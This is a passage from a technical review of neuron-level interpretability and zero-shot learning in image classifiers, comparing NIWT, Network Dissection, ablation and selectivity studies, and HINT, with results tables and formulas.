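| CUB | VGG-16 | fine-tuned | 36.0 | 35.0 | 37.0 |
| CUB | VGG-16 | fixed | 31.6 | 31.5 | 26.7 |
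| CUB | ResNet-101 | fine-tuned | 34.5 | 34.5 | 27.7 |
| CUB | ResNet-101 | fixed | 34.4 | 29.9 | 17.3 |

NIWT beat both rivals in three of the eight, always with a fine-tuned network. It came between them once and last four times.

Fine-tuning raised NIWT's H by 10 to 13 points in every case, while it raised H for ALE and Deep Embed in some cases and lowered it in others. A better classifier can't fully explain NIWT's gain, because on AWA2 the fine-tuned VGG-16 was hardly better at recognising seen animals than the fixed one (92.32% against 91.44%), yet NIWT's H was 12 points higher. Perhaps fine-tuning gives the convolutional layers more neurons that respond to the features in the descriptions. That would fit the idea behind NIWT, though the experiments don't test it.

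Some of the poor results reflect a bad balance between the scores of seen and unseen classes more than an inability to recognise the unseen ones. With the fixed VGG-16 on AWA2, NIWT recognised 43.8% of the photographs of unseen animals, the highest unseen accuracy of any method on that dataset. But its accuracy on seen animals was only 30.7%, down from 91.44% before NIWT added the ten new classes. The network was evidently assigning photographs of seen animals to the new classes. Chao and colleagues subtract a constant from the seen-class scores; adding one instead might have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

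The printed CUB results contain two inconsistencies. The accuracies given for the fixed VGG-16 (17.0% and 54.6%) have a harmonic mean of 25.9, not 26.7. The discrepancy for the fixed ResNet-101 is harder to explain, because Selvaraju and colleagues report that its accuracy on seen birds rises from 28.26% to 57.7% when they add the unseen species. Adding classes cannot raise this accuracy, since NIWT leaves the seen-class weights unchanged, so the two figures presumably come from different set-ups. NIWT came last in both settings, and neither discrepancy affects its best results.

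Selvaraju and colleagues tuned the methods in a way that favours the older ones. They chose the settings of ALE and Deep Embed on the test set itself, to show the best these methods could do, but chose NIWT's settings on classes held out from the seen ones. Tuning on the test set can make a large difference. With a fixed ResNet-101, ALE's previously published H on AWA2 was 23.9, compared with 33.8 after tuning on the test set, though on CUB both figures were 34.4.

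Even so, the tuned results aren't always an upper bound. Manigrasso, Lamberti and Morra (2026), in *Boosting zero-shot learning through neuro-symbolic integration*, list an H of 45.1 on AWA2 for Deep Embed, higher than any result Selvaraju and colleagues got from it. The size of NIWT's lead on AWA2 therefore depends on which Deep Embed result it is compared with. Selvaraju and colleagues report a lead of about 10% over Deep Embed on the same fine-tuned VGG-16. The lead is 5.5 points over Deep Embed's best result in their table, and 3 points over the 45.1.

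On CUB the lead over ALE is one point, and the results don't include a measure of how much H varies between runs. As a rough guide, when Manigrasso and colleagues ran their own method three times on CUB, H had a standard deviation of 1.2. *Feature Generating Networks for Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) had already reported a better result on CUB than the 37.0, reaching 49.7 with the same attributes and the same division of species into seen and unseen classes. Its method trains one network to turn a description and some random numbers into artificial image features, then trains an ordinary classifier on real features of the seen classes and artificial features of the unseen ones.

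### Captions

Captions did much worse than attributes. With averaged word2vec lists as the descriptions, NIWT's H on CUB was 23.6 for the fine-tuned VGG-16 and 23.8 for the fine-tuned ResNet-101. ALE and Deep Embed, which had the advantage of using attributes, scored at least 29.9 on CUB.

With captions, VGG-16's accuracy on unseen birds fell from 31.5% to 15.9%. ResNet-101's accuracy on unseen birds rose slightly, from 20.7% to 22.1%, but its accuracy on seen birds fell from 41.8% to 25.7%.

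Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that averaging the captions of a class was too crude, but averaging alone can't explain the result. *Feature Generating Networks for Zero-Shot Learning* also averages the captions of each species, and there captions did better than attributes, with an H of 54.0 against 49.7, or 45.1 against 34.4 without the artificial features. The difference is that it encodes whole sentences with a network that Reed and colleagues had trained on bird photographs and their captions, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues used word2vec, which learned from text alone.

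A test by Christensen and colleagues also suggests that the encoding matters. They measured how well ICIS could tell the unseen bird species apart using only encoded class names. Accuracy was 6.0% with word lists learned from Wikipedia and 27.8% with the text encoder of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that learned to match texts with images. NIWT might therefore have done better with captions if it had used an encoder trained on both images and text, but Selvaraju and colleagues didn't try one.

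### Layers, noise and input images

The choice of layer strongly affects the results. On AWA2 with the fine-tuned VGG-16, H was 48.1 with importances from conv5_3, 39.3 from conv4_3 and 35.5 from conv3_3. Two earlier layers gave 23.8 and 20.8. This rise with depth would be expected if later layers respond to patterns that people name, such as hooves and stripes. The earliest layers also have fewer channels, so their importance vectors carry less information, but that doesn't explain the gap of almost 9 points between conv4_3 and conv5_3, which both have 512 channels. The 48.1 is also the main test result, so if Selvaraju and colleagues chose conv5_3 because of this comparison, NIWT too got some help from the test set.

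Beyond the convolutional layers, H was 40.2 for fc6 and 1 for fc7, where NIWT in effect predicts the final weights directly. H can be this low even when a network has learned a good deal about the unseen classes, if the seen classes outscore them almost every time. This happened when Christensen and colleagues trained a simple version of ICIS with squared error. Its H was 0.0 on CUB and 4.0 on AWA2, yet it recognised 41.4% of the unseen birds and 46.8% of the unseen animals when it could choose only among unseen classes. Replacing squared error with the cosine raised H to 49.5 and 42.2. NIWT already used the cosine, so its failure at fc7 must have some other cause. Measuring its accuracy among the unseen classes alone would have shown whether the weights were useless or merely too small.

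The fitting step still worked when the noise was ten times the size of the signal, but with even more noise, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing.

The images used in the fitting have a smaller effect than one might expect:

| Images used in the fitting | Unseen accuracy (%) | Seen accuracy (%) | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.9 | 41.0 | 30.2 |
| ImageNet photographs | 31.5 | 44.9 | 37.0 |
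| Photographs of seen birds | 36.4 | 40.0 | 38.1 |

These results are for VGG-16 on CUB. Random noise gives four-fifths of the H that ImageNet photographs give, so most of what the new classifier needs must come from the network and the predicted importances. Photographs of seen birds raise unseen accuracy by about 5 points and lower seen accuracy by the same amount. H rises only because unseen accuracy was lower to begin with.

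### Tests of the explanations

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested NIWT's explanations. They report that on CUB with VGG-16, its text explanations, which list the k highest-scoring attributes, included 83.9% of the attributes true of the photograph.

The 83.9% figure is hard to interpret without knowing k. If a bird has one attribute from each of CUB's 28 groups, a list of five can include at most 5 of the 28, or 18%. So either k was much larger than the five attributes in the workshop version's examples, or 83.9% is the share of listed attributes that were true. Either way, the score needs a baseline, because some attributes, such as black eyes, are true of many birds, and a fixed list of the most common attributes might also score well.

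An explanation could also score highly without reflecting how the network made its decision. Importance vectors are similar for all photographs of a class, so the backward map can do well by identifying the class from its vector and returning that class's description. For an unseen bird the test is close to circular, because NIWT fitted the weights to the bird's description, and matching attributes show that the description can be recovered from those weights.

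*Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention* (2022) makes a related objection to explanations that people annotate before training. Different networks will yield the same explanations, so these needn't describe what any of the networks has learned. The objection applies only partly to NIWT, because its backward map has the same class description as its training target for every network but takes the network's own importances as input.

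In the other test, Selvaraju and colleagues measured how much of each Grad-CAM heat map's activation lay inside the box that CUB's annotators drew around the bird. The average was 0.80 for seen species and 0.79 for unseen ones. This is good evidence that the classifiers for unseen species rely on the bird about as much as those for seen species do, and don't rely mainly on branches or sky.

A score of 0.79 is less impressive if the boxes are large. If a bird's box fills half of the picture, a heat map spread evenly over the whole picture would score 0.5. The new classifiers also share their convolutional layers with the old ones, and after fine-tuning on birds, many channels in those layers probably respond to birds regardless of the weights that follow. The test doesn't distinguish between parts of a bird, so a map that highlights the tail when the description mentions a red crown gets the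 full score. CUB's marked body parts would have allowed a stricter test.

Neither test shows that NIWT picked the right neurons, since Selvaraju and colleagues didn't remove the chosen neurons or compare them with random ones. They also didn't score the neuron names, but judged them from a figure of examples and concluded that the names represent what the network has learned.

### Zero-shot learning in 2025 and 2026

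Results on both datasets have improved greatly since 2018. Many recent methods use a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and processes each patch using information from the others.

*Fine-Grained Zero-Shot Learning with Attribute-Centric Representations* (2025) presents one such method, ACR. It sends each patch through a few of about 20 small add-on networks, which come to specialise in different patterns. It then scores every patch for every attribute, keeps the most relevant patches for each attribute, and compares the resulting list of attributes with the description of each class. RLVC, from *Incentivizing Generative Zero-Shot Learning via Outcome-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Visual Cues* (2026), generates artificial features for unseen classes, much like the 2017 method, but also rewards the generator when a classifier can use them. FLPN, by Manigrasso and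 colleagues, computes a typical feature vector for each class from its attributes and adds logical rules to training, such as the rule that a single photograph may lack some of its class's attributes.

| Method | Year | Network | H on AWA2 | H on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIWT | 2018 | VGG-16 | 48.1 | 37.0 |
| NIWT | 2018 | ResNet-101 | 40.5 | 27.7 |
| ACR | 2025 | ViT | 79.7 | 77.2 |
| RLVC | 2026 | ViT | 80.4 | 81.2 |
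| FLPN | 2026 | ResNet-101 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| FLPN | 2026 | ViT | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Another method from late 2025, in *Multi-Granularity Mutual Refinement Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (2025), reached 73.3 on AWA2 and 75.9 on CUB. NIWT's best results are now about 34 points behind on AWA2 and 44 on CUB. Better networks explain some of the gap, since a plain ViT that predicts attributes, without ACR's additions, reaches 67.8 and 63.8. But FLPN beats NIWT by 34 points on AWA2 and 47 on CUB when both use ResNet-101, so most of the progress on that network must have come from better methods.

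Comparison tables in this field need to be read with some care. The AWA2 figures that Manigrasso and colleagues report for the ZeroMamba method are almost exactly the CUB figures in the RLVC paper, and their CUB figures are almost exactly its AWA2 figures, so the columns are probably swapped in one of the papers.

Attribute tables are still useful, especially for birds. When RLVC used encoded class names instead of attributes, its H fell from 81.2 to 59.7 on CUB, but only from 80.4 to 73.5 on AWA2. The encoder evidently gets more information about appearance from a name like "giraffe" than from the name of a sparrow species. In the same paper, CLIP has an H of 55.0 on CUB when given only the class names.

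### Adding classes to a finished network

The leading methods train a system for zero-shot learning from the start, or at least train it on photographs of the seen classes, whereas NIWT only aimed to add new classes to an existing classifier. ICIS shares this aim, which makes it a fairer comparison, and it doesn't even use photographs. Its H is 56.5 on CUB, almost 20 points above NIWT's, but on AWA2 it is 51.6, only 3.5 points higher. On AWA2 the two methods recognise unseen animals about equally well, at 35.6% for ICIS with ResNet-101 and 35.3% for NIWT with VGG-16. ICIS is ahead because it keeps 93.3% accuracy on the seen animals, against NIWT's 75.5%.

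Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, pursue the same aim with less machinery. They encode a text description of each seen class with CLIP and put the results in the columns of a table $Z$. The existing classifier's weights for those classes form the columns of a second table, $W$. A single formula then gives a linear map from descriptions to weights:

$$\hat{P} = W Z^{\top}\,(Z Z^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

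Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ limits how much the map depends on patterns that appear in only a few descriptions. Multiplying $\hat{P}$ by the encoded description of a new class gives that class's weights without gradual training. To avoid the usual bias, CAST converts the seen and unseen scores into probabilities separately, then chooses from the group whose top answer has the higher probability. Its H is 60.9 on AWA2 and 46.9 on CUB. Since this map is linear and produces the final weights directly, linearity alone can't explain why NIWT failed at fc7. The descriptions may matter more, because CLIP's text encoder has learned from images.

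Heyden and colleagues also identify a limit that applies to NIWT. A linear map learned from seen classes has no information about any part of a new description that no combination of the seen descriptions can reproduce. They measure this part as

$$\rho_u = \lVert (I - Z Z^{\dagger})\, \mathbf{z}_u \rVert$$

where $\mathbf{z}_u$ is the encoded description of unseen class $u$, scaled to length 1, and $Z Z^{\dagger}$ keeps only what the seen descriptions can reproduce. The value runs from 0, when they cover the new class completely, to 1, when they have nothing in common with it. On AWA2, predicted weights were close to the true ones for the giraffe and the dolphin, which had values near 0. The blue whale had the highest value and the largest error.

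NIWT's map has the same limitation. If no seen animal had tusks, the "tusks" column of the map would receive no training, and the prediction for a walrus would use that column's initial values. In general, 40 seen animals can determine the map for at most 40 independent combinations of the 85 attributes. Someone using the map to pick neurons for a new species could first calculate $\rho_u$ from the attribute tables, and trust the ranking less when $\rho_u$ is high.

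NIWT is no longer among the classifiers being compared, as the papers on ACR, RLVC, FLPN and CAST all leave it out of their results tables. None of these methods replaces NIWT's ranking of neurons, because none predicts from a description which channels of an existing network matter. The specialised networks in ACR come closest to named neurons. Some respond to mottled plumage and others to blocks of solid colour or to foliage, but the evidence is again a figure of examples.

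Work on naming neurons has continued separately. *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention* learns a link between what a network's filters respond to and the meanings of words. It can describe filters with words that don't appear in the annotations of its training images, whereas NIWT can only choose names from its attribute list.

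## Do neurons that match labelled objects matter to the network's decisions?

NIWT names a neuron after the classes it helps to recognise, so a neuron that responds to open water could be named after a seabird's bill. Network Dissection instead names a neuron after what it responds to, by comparing its activation map with image regions that already have labels, such as "tree" or "snow". This name doesn't show whether the neuron affects any decision.

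### Matching activation maps to labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for convolutional classifiers. Its probe dataset, Broden, combines five older collections and covers about 1,200 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the images have a label for every pixel, according to *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (2017), a short version of the same work. A later and larger study, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), instead used a segmentation model, a separate network that labels pixels automatically.

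The 2020 version first runs the probe images through the network and records a neuron's activation at every position. It sets the neuron's threshold at the value its activation exceeds in only 1% of positions across all the images. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of its image and marks the pixels above the threshold. Some images have many marked pixels and others have none.

Let $a_n(x,p)$ be the activation of neuron $n$ at pixel $p$ of image $x$, and let $t_n$ be its threshold. Let $s_q(x,p)$ be 1 where concept $q$ is present and 0 elsewhere. The match between the neuron and the concept is their intersection over union (IoU):

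$$\text{IoU}_{n,q} = \frac{P\,[\,s_q(x,p) = 1 \ \text{and}\ a_n(x,p) > t_n\,]}{P\,[\,s_q(x,p) = 1 \ \text{or}\ a_n(x,p) > t_n\,]}$$

The probabilities are shares of all pixels in all probe images. Suppose there are 100 images of 10,000 pixels each, or a million pixels in total, and the threshold marks 10,000 of them. If snow covers 6,000 pixels and 2,000 of those are marked, the union is 10,000 + 6,000 − 2,000 = 14,000 pixels, and the IoU is 2,000 / 14,000, or about 0.14.

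The fixed 1% limits the score. If sky covers 200,000 of the million pixels, even a neuron whose marked pixels all lie in the sky has an IoU of only 10,000 / 200,000, or 0.05. A concept that covers 500 pixels has the same maximum. Low scores are normal for very large and very small things, and ranking concepts by IoU somewhat favours those that cover about 1% of the probe images. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) avoided this by choosing a separate threshold for every pair of neuron and concept.

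Computing the IoU for every pair gives a table like this one, with invented numbers:

| Neuron | Snow | Tree | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Reading along the rows names neuron 1 "snow", neuron 2 "tree" and neuron 3 "house". Neuron 4 stays unnamed if the minimum is 0.04, as in the 2020 study. Reading down a column selects neurons for a concept, and only this reading is guided selection. The best two neurons for "tree" are 2 and 3, although neuron 3 is named "house".

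### How good are the names?

The classifier in the 2020 study is a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and airfields. Bau and colleagues found that the neurons of conv5_3 matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One neuron matched airplanes, though "airplane" was not one of the training labels. Its IoU was only 9.0%, but a simple threshold on its highest activation separated photographs of airplanes from other ImageNet photographs with 85.6% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). A neuron with a low IoU can therefore be a fairly good detector. The segmentation model is also a rough standard, since its average IoU with human labels for objects is 23.4%.

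In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues compared automatic names with human ones for 512 neurons of a network that generates living-room pictures. Crowd workers looked at the images that activated each neuron most and described the highlighted patches in a word or two. For 201 neurons, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The method gave a confident name to 154 of these, and other workers judged 149 of those names accurate. This is a good result for the neurons that people can name, but it leaves out the 311 on which the workers didn't agree.

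In one of the five failures, workers called a neuron "sofa" after seeing its 20 strongest images, while the method called it "ceiling" because ceilings dominated in a sample of 1,000. The workers rated the method's label as wrong, although it was based on more evidence than theirs.

### Removing neurons from the scene classifier

To find out which neurons matter, Bau and colleagues ablated each conv5_3 neuron in turn, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. Both sides of this test count equally, so guessing gives 50%. They ranked the neurons by the accuracy lost on training photographs, then removed whole groups and measured accuracy on other photographs. The results for ski resorts were:

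| Neurons removed (of 512) | Ski resort accuracy (%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important | 64.0 | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 492 least important | 77.7 | 2.1 |

For ski resorts, removing four neurons eliminated 17.4 of the 31.4 points by which the network beat guessing. Removing 20 eliminated nearly all of them, and keeping only those 20 preserved 27.7. Across the 365 classes, removing each class's 20 most important neurons left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6%.

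The four neurons that mattered most for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons by ablation and only then looked up which labelled concepts they matched, so the labels did not guide the selection. The result therefore does not show that matching these objects made the neurons important.

The names are still informative, because they could have been unrelated to ski resorts, such as "sofa" and "ceiling". They suggest that the network recognises ski resorts partly by things a person would mention, although trees and houses also appear in many other scenes. They don't show that a person could have found these four neurons by searching for snow and mountains. Several neurons may match snow about equally well, and perhaps only one of them affects the ski resort score. To find out, one would have to remove the neuron that best matches each object,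 whatever its rank by ablation, and measure the loss.

An experiment with adversarial attacks supports the ablation ranking. These attacks make the network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. When Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network labelled it a bedroom, activations fell in the neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in neurons for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the neurons that changed most were those that ablation had ranked as important to the original class or the false one.

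### Names in Grad-CAM's explanations

In the journal version of the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues also rank neurons first and name them second. They use Network Dissection to name the neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scenes. For a given photograph and predicted class, they compute each neuron's importance as the average gradient. The names of the five neurons with the highest importance and the five with the lowest serve as a textual explanation.

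For a photograph classified as a bookstore, the top names included "book" and "shelf". The bottom names included "sky", "road", "water" and "car". These had negative importance, which means that more activation of their neurons would lower the bookstore score.

The names have a firmer basis than those from NIWT's backward map, because each one depends on where the neuron responds. A neuron for open water would be named "water" if that concept is on the list. The explanations also omit any neuron whose best IoU is below 0.05, which guards against poor names but can leave out the neurons that matter. In one example, the network predicted "elevator door" and the heat map covered the door, but the text didn't mention a door because the neurons that detect doors had fallen below the minimum. A reader can't tell whether the door is missing for this reason or because the network ignored it.

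The evidence for these explanations consists of examples, and Selvaraju and colleagues chose the neurons by gradient alone. In both the ski resort and bookstore examples, the labelled concepts therefore explain neurons that had already been chosen.

### Removing tree neurons from an image generator

The generator experiments do choose neurons by concept. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to turn random numbers into images that resemble its training images. Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 neurons in one layer of a GAN that generates pictures of churches by their IoU with "tree". Setting the top 20 neurons, about 4% of the layer, to zero reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 generated images. The churches stayed the same, and where trees had hidden parts of a building, the new images showed plausible walls and windows.

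A proper control would remove 20 other neurons and count the tree pixels again. *GAN Dissection*, which had already run the tree experiment in 2018, used this kind of control, but for a different purpose. Bau and colleagues looked at the images that activated each neuron most strongly and picked out 20 neurons that seemed to cause visible flaws. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. Removing the 20 neurons lowered the distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random neurons gave 43.17. People preferred the repaired images to the originals 72.4% of the time, and preferred images made without the random neurons to the originals 49.9% of the time.

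If removing 20 random neurons changes the whole picture so little, it probably wouldn't remove half of the trees. The churches didn't change, which also suggests that the trees weren't lost through general damage to the network. Counting the trees left after removing random neurons would be better evidence than either of these facts. The tree experiment also uses the segmentation model twice, first to rank the neurons and then to count the tree pixels. If the model labels some bushes as trees, that error affects both steps.

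For trees, the comparison in *GAN Dissection* is between two ways of choosing neurons with the help of labels. One takes the neurons with the highest IoU. The other looks for those with the largest average causal effect, defined as

$$\delta_{G \to q} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,s_q(x_{\text{on}})\,] - \mathbb{E}\,[\,s_q(x_{\text{off}})\,]$$

Here $x_{\text{on}}$ is an image generated with the neurons in group $G$ forced to a high value, and $x_{\text{off}}$ is the same image with them set to zero. Bau and colleagues divide the result by the concept's usual share of the image. If trees cover 30% of the picture with the neurons on, 10% with them off and 20% normally, the effect is (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.2 = 1.

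There are too many groups of 20 to test them all, so the procedure gives every neuron a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly to switch it. These numbers start out proportional to the IoU. The procedure then adjusts them to increase the effect on trees, with a penalty that keeps them small. Removing neurons in the resulting order eliminated more trees than removing them in order of IoU. The best matches are a reasonable starting point, but some neurons that match trees less well do more to produce trees than neurons that match better.

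Even when neurons are chosen for their causal effect on an object, removing them doesn't always remove the object. In a network that generates images of conference rooms, removing 20 neurons per object erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network treats chairs as an essential part of a conference room. Another possible reason is that many neurons match the same object. In their generators of dining rooms and living rooms, 31 neurons in one layer matched tables or parts of tables and 65 matched sofas, so removing 20 would leave many others in place.

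The effect also depends on the surroundings. When Bau and colleagues set the 20 neurons that best matched "door" to high values at one spot, a door often appeared if the spot was on a building, but almost never if it was in a tree or the sky.

These results don't carry over directly to classifiers. A generator computes the image from its neurons' activations, so a neuron that is active exactly where trees appear has a fair chance of contributing to them. A classifier's neurons respond to an existing image, so one of them can match trees perfectly and still have no effect on the class scores, like neuron B in the woodpecker example.

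### Does a good match predict importance in a classifier?

Bau and colleagues found some evidence that neurons matching labelled objects matter to the network's decisions. They counted how many of the 365 classes had each conv5_3 neuron among their four most important. The average across the 512 neurons was nearly three classes. Neurons that were important to many classes had higher IoU scores than those important to one class or none.

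How common a concept is might explain part of this correlation. Trees appear in dozens of kinds of scene, so a tree neuron has many chances to matter. Trees also occupy many pixels, so the neuron's 1% is more likely to land on them than on something rare. Comparing only neurons whose concepts are equally common would show how much of the correlation remains.

An earlier study had pointed the other way. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons that favour one class matter more than others. They averaged each neuron's activation for every class and computed its class selectivity:

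$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the average for the neuron's favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average over all the others. A neuron with averages of 6 and 2 has a selectivity of 0.5. The value is 0 if the neuron is equally active for every class and 1 if it is active for only one.

They then removed neurons one at a time from three networks and measured each neuron's importance by how much the error on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed none. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet,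 removing selective neurons again raised the error no more than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying networks through their most selective neurons may be misleading.

The method of removal probably didn't cause this result. Setting a neuron to zero could do artificial damage, but Morcos and colleagues found that fixing neurons at their average activation did more damage.

Class selectivity, however, is different from matching an object. Suppose a neuron detects trees perfectly, and its average activation is 6 in the half of the scene classes that contain trees and 0 in the rest. Its class selectivity is then only about (6 − 3) / (6 + 3), or 0.33. Morcos and colleagues say they didn't measure selectivity for features, and they leave open whether their result extends to it.

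The other weakness is the use of overall error, which can hide large drops in accuracy on individual classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations and measured accuracy for every class. They used AlexNet, an older convolutional network, trained on the 365 scenes. Removing a neuron that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Removing a neuron for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%.

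For more than half of the neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the neuron cut accuracy on at least one class by more than 10%, although no removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%. Taking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, since a few classes will do badly by chance, but chance can't account for a loss of 50%. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing the five neurons most important to a class cut its accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten cut it by more than 40%. Removing the same number of random neurons, a control missing for the church trees, had a negligible effect.

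As a further control, they blended all the neurons of a layer by a random rotation and removed the blends one at a time. Removing a single neuron did more damage to the class it affected most than removing a blend did. The original Network Dissection work similarly found that single neurons matched concepts better than random blends did. Individual neurons therefore seem to be a sensible unit of explanation for these networks, as well as a convenient one.

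Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective neurons reduces overall accuracy less than removing others. For the worst-hit class, however, removing the most selective neurons reduced accuracy the most. A neuron's best IoU also predicted the drop in accuracy for that class, but less strongly than class selectivity did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that neurons that match an object contribute to many classes, which agrees with the later finding on VGG-16.

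In the test most relevant to guided selection, they checked whether a neuron's concept scores can predict which class depends on it most. They trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights. They then trained a simple classifier on the neurons in the last convolutional layer of three copies. Its input was a neuron's IoU with every concept, and its target was the class most harmed by removing that neuron. For the neurons of the other two copies, the classifier predicted the right class, out of 365, 38.67% of the time.

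Concept labels carry information about importance, since random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time. They did about as well as two unguided measures. The neuron's selectivity for each class identified the right class for 38.08% of neurons, and the correlation between its activation and each class's predicted probability did so for 38.28%. The two test networks have 512 of these neurons in total, and the concept scores were right for two more of them than the better unguided measure. Each of the three measures pointed to the wrong class for more than 60% of neurons.

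### Later work on the dispute

Ablation has a limit that affects both sides. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that removing a neuron from a finished network can't show whether the network needed such neurons in the first place. They therefore changed the training. Their loss adds the average selectivity of all neurons to the usual classification error:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\, \mu_{SI}$$

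where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity, first within each layer and then across layers. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selective neurons and a negative one discourages them.

Discouraging selectivity did surprisingly little harm to accuracy. An 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, improved from 51.57% to 53.60% accuracy as its average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. A network similar to VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10, lost about 1% accuracy when its selectivity fell to a tenth of its original level. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. Leavitt and Morcos also found that selectivity had declined in combinations of neurons, so it had not merely moved there from single neurons.

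These are strong results about what networks need, but they don't contradict the class-level ablations. A network that could have learned to recognise bedrooms without a bed neuron may still depend on the one it has. To explain an existing classifier, we need to know what it uses, and ablation tests that more directly. Leavitt and Morcos do show that some accurate networks may have few selective neurons. They tested selectivity for classes, so it is uncertain how much the match with objects would decline as class selectivity fell.

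Later evidence is mixed. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a 2018 experiment in which removing many neurons together, instead of one at a time, suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial. Removing neurons one at a time could miss this benefit if selective neurons duplicate each other. The paper still treats class selectivity as a possibly misleading guide to understanding networks. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training data. The selective neurons in a finished network might therefore be partly left over from that stage.

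Training choices also affect how much any single neuron matters. Zhou and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, to AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Removing any one neuron then did much less damage, and far fewer neurons matched a labelled concept. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, also reduced the class-specific damage, and Morcos and colleagues found that it lowered selectivity. ResNet-101 uses batch normalization and the original VGG-16 doesn't, which may be one reason NIWT did better with VGG-16 in all four comparisons of the two networks, though the networks differ in many other ways.

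## What do hierarchies and ontologies add?

Network Dissection compares neurons with a flat list of concepts. "Dog" and "animal" are separate entries, and the method doesn't use the fact that every dog is an animal. A hierarchy such as WordNet records that fact. An ontology expresses such relations in formal logic, so a program can infer that a picture containing a skyscraper also contains a building. With this kind of knowledge, researchers might find neurons for broad concepts that nobody labelled in the images and name neurons from a far larger vocabulary.

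### Selecting neurons at every level of a hierarchy

*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) selects neurons for concepts throughout WordNet, from "canine" up to "animal". It uses networks trained on ImageNet, whose labels are specific, such as "husky" and "Persian cat". WordNet lists which classes are mammals, so a photograph of a husky can also serve as an example of a mammal, even though no photograph has the label "mammal". HINT therefore needs no outlined regions or new annotation.

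HINT begins by finding the parts of each photograph that matter to its class. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations at every position of a chosen layer, averaged over several copies of the photograph with random noise added. If $\mathbf{a}_{ij}$ holds the activations of all the layer's neurons at row $i$ and column $j$, the relevance of that position is the length of the gradient vector:

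$$s_{ij} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial o_c}{\partial \mathbf{a}_{ij}} \right\rVert$$

HINT rescales these values to a range of 0 to 1. It treats positions at 0.5 or above as examples of the concept and the rest as background.

The next step is to train a linear classifier for each concept $q$. Its input $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of activations at one position, and its output is a confidence between 0 and 1:

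$$L_q(\mathbf{r}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_q \cdot \mathbf{r})$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into that range. The classifier for "mammal" learns to separate positions on mammals from positions on birds, cars and background.

The weights $\mathbf{w}_q$ would give a quick ranking of neurons, but a weight can be misleading when neurons overlap. If two neurons carry the same information, the classifier may put all its weight on one of them. HINT instead uses a version of the Shapley value, which averages a neuron's contribution over many groups of other neurons. It draws $M$ random groups $G_1, \ldots, G_M$ that leave out neuron $n$, and retrains the classifier for each group with and without $n$, replacing the activations of all the excluded neurons with random values. The score is

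$$\phi_{n,q} = \frac{1}{M\,|R|} \sum_{\mathbf{r} \in R} \left| \sum_{i=1}^{M} \Bigl( L_q^{G_i \cup \{n\}}(\mathbf{r}) - L_q^{G_i}(\mathbf{r}) \Bigr) \right|$$

where $R$ contains positions from all concepts and from the background.

The vertical bars keep positive and negative effects from cancelling out. Suppose a neuron raises the confidence in "bird" by 0.2 on a bird's head and lowers it by 0.2 on a car wheel. Without the bars it would score 0, but with them it scores 0.2. A neuron can therefore rank high for a concept because it helps to rule the concept out. True Shapley values also add up to the classifier's total output. Wang and colleagues list this property among HINT's advantages, but the bars remove it.

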